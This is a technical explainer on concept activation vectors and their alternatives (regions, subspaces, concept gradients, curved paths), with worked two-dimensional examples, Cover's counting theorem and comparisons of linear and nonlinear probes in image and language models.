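# Nonlinear, region-based and multi-direction alternatives to concept activation vectors

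## Concept activation vectors and the assumption of one direction

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents a concept people understand, such as "striped" or "curly". Researchers in explainable AI use CAVs to find out whether a network has learned a concept and whether its predictions depend on it. For example, an image classifier that recognises zebras works internally with long lists of unlabelled numbers. If one direction among those numbers corresponds to stripes, an analyst can shift the numbers slightly in that direction and check whether the classifier's output for "zebra" rises.

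Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and applied them to two widely used image classifiers and a model that predicts diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They called the approach "linear interpretability" because it uses a linear function to translate between the network's numbers and human concepts. To support this choice, they cited earlier findings that simple linear classifiers recover meaningful directions from a network's layers.

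The single direction is still commonly used. For example, *ConEx* (2026), a method that marks the parts of an image that matter for a prediction, gives each concept one CAV. Since 2022, though, other researchers have replaced the single direction with a region, a direction that changes with the input, a subspace of several dimensions, a set of vectors, or a curve.

### From a network to a vector

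A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer, and an analyst can cut it at any layer. Call everything before the cut the feature extractor, g, and everything after it the head, l. The whole network f then computes

f(x) = l(g(x))

for an input x. The vector h = g(x), the list of numbers that the chosen layer produces for x, is the representation of x. In an image network the layer usually yields a grid of numbers with several channels, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one long vector. This notation comes from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*; the founding paper uses the letter h for the head, which can confuse anyone who reads the two side by side.

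The user defines the concept with positive examples, which have it, and negative examples, which lack it. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. Their negatives were mostly random images, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar choose images that lack the concept, such as cows when the concept is stripes. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on the choice of negatives, which is rather arbitrary.

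Both sets go through g, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of representations. It computes w·h + b, where w·h is the dot product (the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products) and b is a constant. A positive result means "concept present" and a negative one means "concept absent". The points where the result is zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that is a line if the layer has two dimensions and a plane if it has three. The CAV is the vector w, which is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the "concept present" side.

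There are several ways to compute w. Kim and colleagues' approach allows any ordinary linear classifier, such as a support vector machine or ridge regression, while *ConEx* subtracts the average of the negative examples from the average of the positive ones. Schnoor and colleagues prove that a recent variant, FastCAV, is exactly half this difference when the two sets are equally large, and that strongly regularised ridge regression approaches the same direction. All of these methods return one vector per concept and layer, but *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) showed that a direction that separates the examples well may differ from the direction of the concept itself.

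The CAV says where the concept lies in the layer. To learn whether a prediction depends on it, the analyst needs the head. From here on let l stand for the output for one class, say "zebra". Its gradient ∇l(h) lists how fast that output changes per unit of change in each entry of h. With w scaled to length one, the conceptual sensitivity of the class for input x is

S(x) = w·∇l(h),

the rate at which the class output changes when the representation moves from h in the direction w. A positive value means that a little more of the concept raises the output. To get from single inputs to a class, Kim and colleagues take the share of the class's examples with positive sensitivity:

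TCAV score = (number of class examples with S(x) > 0) / (number of class examples).

TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors". Its score uses only the sign of the sensitivity S(x), so a tiny positive value counts as much as a large one. *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces this count with a smooth function that also accounts for magnitude.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂). Three striped images have the representations (5, 5), (6, 5) and (5, 7), and three images without stripes have (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 3). A support vector machine fits the flat boundary with the widest gap on either side. This gives w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −4.5, scaled so that w has length one. The striped images score 2.5, 3.3 and 3.7, and the others score −2.5, −2.9 and −2.7, so the classifier makes no mistakes. The difference of averages is (4.33, 4), which points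 about six degrees away from w.

Let the head compute the zebra output as l(h) = 4h₁ − ½h₂². Its gradient is (4, −h₂), and the sensitivity works out as 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × h₂ = 3.2 − 0.6h₂. Four zebra images give these values:

| Zebra image | Representation h | Gradient ∇l(h) | Sensitivity w·∇l(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | 1.4 |
| B | (5, 4) | (4, −4) | 0.8 |
| C | (6, 5) | (4, −5) | 0.2 |
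| D | (5, 7) | (4, −7) | −1.0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Moving image B's representation by 0.1 along w, to (5.08, 4.06), raises the zebra output from 12 to about 12.08, close to the predicted increase of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The gradient changes from row to row because the head is not linear. The vector w stays the same in every row.

### Three assumptions in one vector

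The score of 0.75 assumes that a flat boundary divides the examples in the layer, that the same direction holds at every point, and that one dimension is enough to represent the concept. These assumptions are easy to confuse, partly because researchers tend to discuss them all as the linear representation hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this is a family of claims rather than one hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish between the claim that a linear classifier can read a concept from a layer and the claim that adding a fixed vector can change the concept.

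The method assumes that a flat boundary divides the examples with the concept from those without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar regard this as its central assumption and point out that nothing in training enforces it, since the network never receives the concept labels. In the example, adding one striped image at (−3, −1) is enough to break the assumption. The unstriped image at (1, 2) then lies exactly halfway between the new image and the striped image at (5, 5). Any flat boundary that keeps both striped images on one side also keeps their midpoint there, so no choice of w and b can sort all seven images correctly.

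The software would return a vector even if the assumption failed, because standard linear classifiers tolerate errors. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifiers behind CAVs typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy. The assumption therefore holds only approximately in ordinary practice, and an analyst who looks at the TCAV score without the accuracy cannot tell how closely it holds.

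**The same direction holds at every point.** This assumption can fail even when a flat boundary separates the striped images from the others perfectly. If the true amount of "stripedness" in the six original images is the product h₁h₂, the striped images have amounts of 25, 30 and 35, and the others have 2, 0 and 0. These amounts agree with every label, and the linear classifier still makes no mistakes. But the direction in which the product grows fastest changes from point to point. It is (1, 5) at the point (5, 1) and (5, 1) at the point (1, 5), and these two directions are about 67 degrees apart.

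In this contrived example, following the local direction at each zebra image instead of w changes the four sensitivities to 0, −0.6, −1.3 and −0.8. The score falls from 0.75 to zero, even though the labels, the representations and the head are unchanged.

Real networks show something similar. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linearly identifiable concepts from linearly traversable ones. A flat boundary may separate the two ends of a scale even when the states in between lie off the straight line that joins them. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved a language model's representations in a straight line from one weekday to another, and the model's answers jumped between days that are not neighbours.

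A CAV reduces each representation to one number, w·h, which assumes that one dimension is enough to capture a concept. This suits a concept that is present or absent, or that comes in degrees, but it is harder to apply to the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday at the far right, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal position, 0.62. Tilting the axis separates them, but no straight axis can keep all seven days next to their neighbours, because the ends of a line do not meet.

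A concept can need two dimensions without breaking linearity in the wider sense. Yao and colleagues stress that a circle, for example, lies in a plane, which is a linear object. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason to distinguish how many dimensions a concept needs from whether it is linear. They studied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a representation into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Two common designs coped with concepts of differing dimension but needed flat boundaries, while a third could handle some curved boundaries but struggled when the dimension varied.

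There is no single answer to how often the assumptions fail. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features that way. Circular and spiral representations in several language models contradict the strong form, as do concentric shells in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. The weak form is hard to refute, and success with one concept in one model is little evidence of success with another. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, concept definition and dataset.

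### Which assumption each alternative drops

**Regions** replace the flat boundary with one that can curve. Crabbé and van der Schaar require only that positives and negatives cluster in different parts of the layer's representation space. They fit a classifier with a kernel, a function that scores how close two representations are, so the boundary can bend around several clusters. A curved boundary has no single perpendicular, so there is no w to put into the sensitivity formula. Instead, they calculate the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. This calculation doesn't involve the head, so the share measures something different from sensitivity. All four zebra images in the table lie on the striped side of the original boundary, so their share would be 1, although image D has a negative sensitivity.

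**Gradients through nonlinear predictors** avoid assuming either a flat boundary or a fixed direction. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) trains a nonlinear model to predict the concept and takes its gradient at each input, so the direction varies from point to point, as in the example with the product. Each concept is still a single number. The method keeps the head in the calculation and measures how the output responds to the concept, so it stays closer to the original purpose of a CAV than region-based methods do.

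**Subspaces** drop only the restriction to one dimension. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) define a concept as a linear subspace whose dimension can vary between concepts. They justify keeping linearity by arguing that only linear operations follow the last hidden layer, so the rest of the network can use only what is linearly separable there. This argument does not apply to earlier layers, for which they describe curved structures as an interesting idea.

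Some methods represent a concept with a set of vectors instead of one direction for all the data, but still get each vector from a linear classifier. Because a CAV changes with the data and the training run, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, fit 1,000 classifiers to random subsets of the examples and describe the resulting vectors with a Gaussian distribution. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, compute one vector for each image and look for clusters, which may show that a network splits "car" into near and distant cars. They also object to representing concepts as regions, because concepts such as "car" and "truck" can overlap in a layer, and then even a curved boundary can't separate them cleanly.

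**Curved paths** have no fixed direction but still use a single coordinate, the position along the curve. Butt and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues use these paths for steering (changing a representation to change the model's output) rather than for scoring classes. The approach needs concepts with ordered values, such as age or hair curliness. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from a model's layers, leaves curved methods for unordered concepts, such as kinds of animals, to future work.

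Most of these alternatives contain the CAV as a special case. A region with a flat border is one side of a hyperplane, and a subspace may have just one dimension. Bai and colleagues show that a linear concept predictor yields the CAV's sensitivity up to a positive scaling factor, and Butt and colleagues show that a straight path yields one fixed vector. In principle, these more general alternatives can therefore fit any set of examples at least as well as a CAV, whether or not the network uses the extra structure.

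## When a layer does not separate a concept with a hyperplane

In the two-dimensional example above, one image was added deliberately so that no flat boundary could separate the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a more natural case, in which a network classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows without error, yet no flat boundary separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from those without stripes (lions and cows).

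### The stripes example

Suppose the layer has two dimensions and the centres of the four classes are at the corners of a square. Let the head compute each class output as the dot product of h with that class's centre, so the tiger output is h₁ + h₂, the lion output is h₁ − h₂, and so on.

| Class | Centre | Stripes | Tiger output | Zebra output | Lion output | Cow output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
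| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Every class gets its highest output at its own centre, so this linear head classifies all four correctly. A CAV for stripes would need a vector w and a constant b that make w·h + b positive for the tiger and the zebra:

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0
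−w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

Adding the two lines gives 2b > 0. For the lion and the cow the result has to be negative:

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0
−w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding these gives 2b < 0. Since b cannot be both positive and negative, no hyperplane separates the striped animals from the others. Geometrically, the line from tiger to zebra crosses the line from lion to cow at (0, 0), so that point would have to lie on both sides of the boundary. A hyperplane can classify at most three of the four classes correctly, for instance by separating only the tigers from the rest, which gives 75% accuracy if the classes are equally common.

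Subtracting one set's average from the other's also fails to give a direction, because the striped and unstriped centres both average to (0, 0). If the two sets are equally large, logistic regression, ridge regression and support vector machines also return w = 0, because the gradient of their training loss at w = 0 is proportional to this difference of averages, which is zero.

Real samples are never this even, so the software will nearly always return some vector. With 120 tigers and 80 zebras among the positives, and 100 lions and 100 cows among the negatives, the difference of averages is (0.2, 0.2), which points towards the tigers. The TCAV score for stripes is then 1 for the tiger class and 0 for the zebra class. With 80 tigers and 120 zebras, the vector reverses and the two scores swap, because they reflect the mix of animals in the sample rather than stripes.

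Nearly coinciding averages do occur in language models. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared 100 tweets containing hate speech with 100 that did not. In both GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, the average distance between the two groups was only 1.2% greater than the average distance within them. Ponde and colleagues point out that two groups can share a centre but spread around it differently. The measure they use for this difference is 0 for identical spreads and would be 1.41 for the stripes example, where the striped animals lie along one diagonal and the others along the other. For hate speech it was 0.42 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.49 in BERT-large, and only the first was larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.025 against 0.130). A hyperplane might still separate the groups, because in a layer with 2,880 dimensions, a small but consistent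 difference along one of them would hardly change the average distances.

### How many dimensions the failure needs

The square is a problem only because its four corners lie in one plane. The centres c₁ to c_K of K classes are affinely independent if none of them lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that passes through the others. Three points are affinely independent if they do not lie on one line, and four if they do not lie in one plane. K centres therefore need at least K − 1 dimensions to be affinely independent.

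When the centres are affinely independent, a hyperplane can separate any group of classes from the rest. To see why, choose a target value for each class, t = 1 if it has the concept and t = −1 if it doesn't, and look for a w and b that hit every target exactly. Subtracting the equation for the first class from the others leaves

w·(c_k − c₁) = t_k − t₁, for k = 2, …, K.

These K − 1 equations always have a solution w because affine independence makes the vectors c_k − c₁ linearly independent. Setting b = t₁ − w·c₁ then satisfies the equation for the first class.

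The four animals become separable if the layer has a third dimension and the tiger's centre moves from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1) while the other three stay at height 0. Then w = (−1, −1, 4) and b = −1 give 1 for the tiger and the zebra and −1 for the lion and the cow, and each centre is 0.24 from the boundary. If the tiger's centre rises by only 0.1, a separating hyperplane still exists, but the distance shrinks to 0.025, and any realistic scatter of tigers around their centre will put many of them on the wrong side. Proving that the centres are separable is therefore of little use when they lie close to a plane.

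Radon's theorem (1921) states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups that no hyperplane separates. So if a layer has fewer than K − 1 dimensions, at least one grouping of the K class centres cannot be separated, though that grouping may not be a concept anyone cares about. A wider layer can fail only if the centres are affinely dependent, and even then only for some groupings. The four corners of the square allow 16 ways of marking each class as "concept" or "no concept", and a line can produce 14 of them, all except stripes and its opposite.

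### Cover's theorem

The number 14 follows from Cover's function counting theorem, a general formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) traces the underlying count to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. The theorem requires the points to be in general position, which for a boundary with a free constant b means that no hyperplane contains more than d of them.

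Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that a hyperplane can produce. If one of the suitable hyperplanes can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, and the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise the new point's side is already fixed and there is only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so if C(N, d) is the number of separable labellings of N points in d dimensions,

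C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

Orhan counts hyperplanes through the origin. A free constant b is equivalent to one extra dimension, and with it the solution is

C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ].

The share of the 2^N labellings that a hyperplane can separate equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The share is 1 as long as N is at most d + 1, and exactly one half at N = 2(d + 1). Beyond that it falls quickly, and the drop is steeper in wider layers.

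Crabbé and van der Schaar fit their concept classifiers to 200 positives and 200 negatives. The last hidden layers of their three main networks have very different widths, so the same 400 examples are in very different positions:

| Network | Dimensions d | Every labelling separable up to | Half separable at | Share of labellings of 400 points that are separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 6 points | 12 points | about 6 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
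| Heartbeats | 32 | 33 points | 66 points | about 2 × 10⁻⁷³ |
| Bird species | 2,048 | 2,049 points | 4,098 points | 1 |

If a hyperplane separates all 400 examples in the digit network, that is strong evidence that the layer organises its representations around the concept, because the separation is very unlikely to occur by chance. The same result in the bird network is not evidence of this, because a hyperplane could also separate 400 randomly labelled birds.

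Real concepts may still be separable in narrow layers, despite the tiny numbers in the table, because concept labels are not random and representations of the same class tend to cluster. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that go with whole classes, such as digits that contain a loop, so it makes more sense to count the class centres than the examples. For ten digit classes in five dimensions, the formula gives 764 separable groupings out of 1,024, so a concept picked at random would have about a 75% chance of being separable at the level of the centres. For 200 bird species in 2,048 dimensions, the chance is 100%, provided the centres are in general position.

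### Training examples and new examples

A hyperplane can easily separate training examples in a wide layer, so "linearly separable" can refer to two different findings. It can mean that a hyperplane divides the training examples without error, or that it also classifies new examples correctly, as measured by held-out accuracy. Suppose the stripes square occupies two dimensions of a 2,048-dimensional layer, and the other 2,046 contain only random noise. A linear classifier can then fit 400 training images perfectly by using the noise to tell them apart, but it will classify only about half of the new images correctly.

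Perfect or nearly perfect separation of the training examples is common. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of linear classifiers in large language models, reports that labelled representations are often nearly linearly separable. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) found that a hyperplane divided the training examples without error for all 148 concepts tested in an image classifier, but the average accuracy on new images was 81%. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear classifiers reached high accuracy even on control tasks with random labels, helped by the large number of dimensions.

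This limits what Cover's theorem can explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite it to explain why their linear classifiers fall further behind the kernel classifiers in deeper layers, which are usually narrower. That explanation suits the digit and heartbeat networks but not the last hidden layer of the bird network, where 400 examples in general position are always linearly separable. If a linear classifier does worse than a kernel classifier on new birds there, the cause must be how well it generalises or how it was fitted.

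Depth affects linear separability independently of width. Training a classifier pushes its last hidden layer to make the classes linearly separable, because the head is linear. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers, a linear classifier for 300 classes reaches its highest accuracy only at the end of the network. A concept made up of whole classes benefits from this if the layer is wide enough to keep the class centres affinely independent. Training does not push the layer to separate a concept that varies within a class, such as whether a cat is striped or plain, because the network can classify the cat correctly without it.

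In language models, the ease of reading a concept linearly can change less regularly from layer to layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tracked four concepts through Gemma-2-2B. Toxicity and sentiment were easiest to read in later layers, and truthfulness in middle layers. The score for reasoning fell below its starting level between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. An analyst who looked only at layer 10 could easily conclude that the model has no linear representation of reasoning.

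### Separable concepts with a curved scale

The stripes example uses the same formula as the earlier case in which the amount of "stripedness" was the product h₁h₂, but the examples lie in different places. In the earlier case, all six images had coordinates of zero or more, and a line could separate high products from low ones. Here the examples fill all four corners, so no line can separate the striped animals from the others. A classifier that checks the sign of the product still makes no mistakes, because the product is 1 for the tiger and the zebra and −1 for the lion and the cow.

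An accuracy test detects when no hyperplane separates a concept, but not when the amount of the concept varies nonlinearly with the activations, as it does for some attributes in image generators. To detect this, the analyst needs examples labelled with the amount of the concept, and can then check whether a nonlinear model predicts the amounts in new examples better than a linear model does.

### A procedure for testing a layer

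*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) states the usual reasoning that a model encodes a concept linearly if a linear classifier does well, and nonlinearly if a nonlinear classifier does much better. The second inference needs some precautions, because a linear classifier can also do worse when it has too few examples or poorly chosen settings.

1. Collect equal numbers of positives and negatives, with the classes evenly mixed within each, and set some aside for validation and for a final test.
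2. At several layers, fit a linear classifier and a nonlinear one, such as a support vector machine with a kernel, to the same training examples. Tune the settings of both on the validation examples.
3. Compare the two on the test examples, and ignore their training accuracy.
4. Repeat with more training examples until the accuracies stop rising.
5. Refit both classifiers many times with shuffled labels, to learn what accuracy chance alone produces.

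Training accuracy is also misleading for nonlinear classifiers. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried several kernels on the digit concepts, and one fitted the training set perfectly but did worse on validation examples than the Gaussian kernel they then used. They also ran the shuffling test, and all their classifiers passed except some from two middle layers of the bird network.

The fourth step is to check whether low accuracy is due to the lack of a good hyperplane or to too little data. In the stripes example, more images won't help a linear classifier, whose accuracy can never exceed 75%. If a good hyperplane exists but the layer is wide, accuracy should keep rising as examples are added. Gao and colleagues varied the number of examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and found that accuracy depended mainly on the number of examples per dimension. The number needed varies.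 Kernel classifiers for the digit concepts levelled off in accuracy at about 200 examples per side, while linear support vector machines tested on photographs of faces in *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) were still improving at 500.

| Linear classifier on new examples | Nonlinear classifier on new examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | No better | A hyperplane is enough to detect the concept, though its scale may still be curved |
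| Poor, and no longer improving | Clearly better | The layer contains the concept in a nonlinear arrangement |
| Poor, but still improving | Better | The linear classifier needs more examples or better settings |
| Poor | Poor | The layer lacks the concept, or neither classifier can find it |

Only the case in the second row would justify replacing a CAV. Even then, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible classifier may succeed because of its own power rather than anything in the representation.

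### How often a hyperplane falls short

Recent comparisons mostly report the average gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers rather than the number of concepts that a linear classifier fails to separate. In most of them the gap is small.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the final layers of three vision models, using 500 positive and 500 negative examples per concept where the data allowed. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. With DINOv2, linear support vector machines and logistic regression averaged 0.88 on 39 concepts in face photographs and 0.91 on four concepts in skin lesion images. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and TabPFN, a neural network designed for tabular data, got the same averages.

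The study concludes that there is no statistically significant difference between these linear and nonlinear methods, which is a little too strong. Three of its 24 comparisons between them have p-values below 0.05, all for the face photographs. The 12 comparisons on skin lesions could not have reached that level, because the lowest p-value the test can give with only four concepts is 0.125. Still, any differences are too small to show up in the rounded averages.

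Gao and colleagues compared a linear classifier with xRFM, a nonlinear method, on six language models and six datasets. At the best layer for each, the linear classifier averaged 86.64% on new examples and xRFM averaged 86.37%. The linear classifier's score depended on tuning the penalty that keeps its weights small. With a fixed penalty, it averaged about 83.6%, almost three points below xRFM.

The choice of layer also mattered. On the Cities dataset, xRFM led by 1.2 to 3.5 points in every model when averaged over all layers, but at the best layer the two methods were within half a point of each other. A hyperplane may therefore separate these concepts poorly in some layers of a model and adequately in another. *GENEB* (2026), which covers models of DNA sequences, found that small neural networks outperformed linear classifiers by an average of only 0.011 on a correlation scale where 1 is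 perfect.

The clearest exception comes from *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), which compared linear classifiers with two-layer neural networks on the FSprites image dataset. The classifiers trained on between 25% and 93% of the possible combinations of image properties. These are the accuracies at either end:

| Vision model | Linear, 25% | Nonlinear, 25% | Linear, 93% | Nonlinear, 93% |
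|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ViT-Large, trained with DINO | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| ViT-Large, trained with CLIP | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

In all four models, the nonlinear advantage is larger at 93% than at 25%. A shortage of data for the linear classifier alone would produce the opposite pattern. The first two models have the same architecture, but the gap at 93% is 0.03 in one and 0.12 in the other. Width can't explain this difference, so how a network was trained must also affect whether a hyperplane is enough.

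## Fitting a concept region with a kernel classifier

A concept activation region (CAR) is the part of a layer's activation space in which a classifier with a curved boundary detects the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar designed it for arrangements like the stripes square, where no hyperplane separates the striped animals from the others. Work on CAVs usually treats poor separation by a linear classifier as evidence that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. *FastCAV* (2025), for example, takes this rule from Kim and colleagues. By that rule, the network in the stripes example has not sufficiently learned stripes, although it separates the striped and unstriped animals well.

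### The smoothness assumption

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace linear separability with a condition they call concept smoothness. They adapted it from semi-supervised learning, which trains models on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The condition has two parts:

- The layer's space divides into a region with many more positives than negatives and a remainder with many more negatives than positives.
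- Two points that lie close together in a densely populated part of the space are either both inside the region or both outside it.

The border should therefore run between clusters rather than through them. It can have any shape, including a hyperplane that passes through a gap, and the positives can form any number of clusters.

The definition sets no threshold for "many more", so in practice researchers fit a classifier and measure its accuracy on new examples. Bíla and Farkaš, in *In Search of Meaning*, stress that this is a real test, because a concept's representations could just as well be scattered across the layer without order.

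### From a kernel to a density

The method uses a kernel κ to score how close two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ × distance²),

where the distance is the ordinary one between h and h′. The score is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number γ sets how quickly it falls, so a large γ means a narrow kernel.

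Crabbé and van der Schaar use the kernel to define the concept density ρ. If p₁ to p_N are the representations of the positives and q₁ to q_N those of the negatives, then

ρ(h) = (1/N) × [κ(h, p₁) + … + κ(h, p_N)] − (1/N) × [κ(h, q₁) + … + κ(h, q_N)].

This density is the average closeness of h to the positives minus its average closeness to the negatives. The simplest way to draw a region is to include every point with a positive density. Statisticians call this rule a Parzen window classifier.

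For the stripes example, take the four class centres as the examples and set γ = ½, so the kernel is exp(−distance²/2). The tiger centre (1, 1) is at squared distance 0 from itself, 8 from the zebra centre, and 4 from each of the lion and cow centres. Its density is therefore (1 + e⁻⁴)/2 − e⁻² ≈ 0.37.

| Point | Closeness to striped centres | Closeness to unstriped centres | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
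| Tiger centre (1, 1) | 0.509 | 0.135 | 0.374 |
| Lion centre (1, −1) | 0.135 | 0.509 | −0.374 |
| Origin (0, 0) | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Far corner (3, 3) | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

With these four centres the density simplifies to

ρ(h) = 2 exp(−(h₁² + h₂² + 2)/2) × sinh(h₁) × sinh(h₂).

The function sinh has the same sign as its argument, and the exponential is always positive, so the density is positive exactly where h₁h₂ is positive. The region is therefore the two quadrants that contain the tigers and the zebras.

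The corner (3, 3) is well inside the region, but its density is almost zero because no example lies near it. A low density can therefore mean either that a representation is about as close to the negatives as to the positives, or that it is unlike all the examples. A linear classifier's score, by contrast, would keep growing as a representation moved in the classifier's direction.

### The support vector classifier

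Computing the density takes one kernel evaluation for every example, which becomes slow for large sets. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore draw the region with a support vector classifier, which can ignore many of the examples. It computes

f(h) = α₁y₁κ(h, h₁) + … + α_m y_m κ(h, h_m) + b

and places h in the region if f(h) is positive. Here h₁ to h_m are the representations of all the examples, y is 1 for a positive and −1 for a negative, and b is a constant. The weights α are the ones that maximise

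Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼκ(hᵢ, hⱼ),

subject to Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C. The limit C controls how far a single example can pull the border, and a smaller C tolerates more errors on the training examples. Many examples far from the border usually end up with a weight of zero. The remaining ones are the support vectors, and only they count when the classifier sorts a new input.

The whole procedure is short:

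1. Choose a layer and collect equally large sets of positives and negatives.
2. Run both sets through the feature extractor g, and label the resulting representations 1 or −1.
3. Choose a kernel and fit the support vector classifier.
4. Measure its accuracy on examples that played no part in the fitting.
5. For a new input x, compute g(x) and check whether f(g(x)) is positive.

In the stripes example with C = 1, all four weights reach the limit of 1 and b is zero. The classifier's output is then twice the density, and both rules give the same region. With real data the two rules can give different regions, because the classifier weights the examples unequally and adds a constant.

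The two rules can also use kernels of different widths, so a representation can lie inside the region and still have a negative density. Crabbé and van der Schaar keep the default settings of the software library scikit-learn for the classifier, but search for the density's kernel width in 1,000 trials. The example in Crabbé's published code also fits the classifier before tuning the width.

A kernel score equals the dot product of two points after a transformation Φ maps them into another space, and the support vector classifier looks for a hyperplane in that space. For the Gaussian kernel, this space has infinitely many dimensions, and a hyperplane there can separate any set of distinct examples, whatever their labels. Separating the training examples perfectly is therefore no evidence that the layer contains the concept. The same is true for a linear classifier in a very wide layer.

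### Kernel, width and number of examples

Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend fitting the classifier with several kernels and keeping the one that does best on validation examples. For the digit concepts, this was the Gaussian kernel.

The width of a Gaussian kernel matters most when it is very small or very large. If the kernel is very narrow, each example affects only its immediate surroundings. With γ = 50 in the stripes example, a new tiger at (1.5, 1.5) would have a density of about 10⁻¹¹. If the kernel is very wide, κ is close to 1 − γ × distance², so the squared length of h cancels in the density, leaving 2γ times the dot product of h with the difference between the two averages, plus a constant. A very wide kernel therefore gives nearly the same flat boundary as a CAV computed from the averages, unless the averages coincide, as they do for stripes.

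By default, scikit-learn sets γ to 1/(d·v), where d is the number of dimensions and v is the variance of all the activations pooled together. For the four centres, this gives exactly ½. With this γ, the average squared distance between two examples is at most 2/γ, so a typical pair has a kernel score of roughly e⁻² ≈ 0.14 or more, neither negligible nor close to 1.

This may be why tuning did not help on the bird data. Crabbé and van der Schaar searched over the type of kernel, its width and the penalty for errors, using a method that chooses each new trial based on earlier results. In the last hidden layer of the bird network, the tuned and default classifiers both averaged 93% ± 0.2% accuracy. They conclude that accuracy does not depend heavily on these settings "in this case". A layer with less regularly spread activations could behave differently.

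The number of examples can matter more. For the digits, accuracy levelled off at 200 examples per side. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat that number as a starting point and advise adding examples until the accuracy stabilises.

More examples also make the region more reproducible. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied what happens when an analyst keeps the positives fixed and draws N random negatives. They prove that the variance of the fitted classifier is at most

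2K²/(λ²N),

where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the classifier simple and K² is the largest score that the kernel gives a point with itself, which is 1 for a Gaussian. The proof first shows that swapping one negative for another moves the solution by at most 2K/(λN), and then adds up the effect of all N possible swaps. It leaves out the constant b, so it does not fully settle how much the border itself moves.

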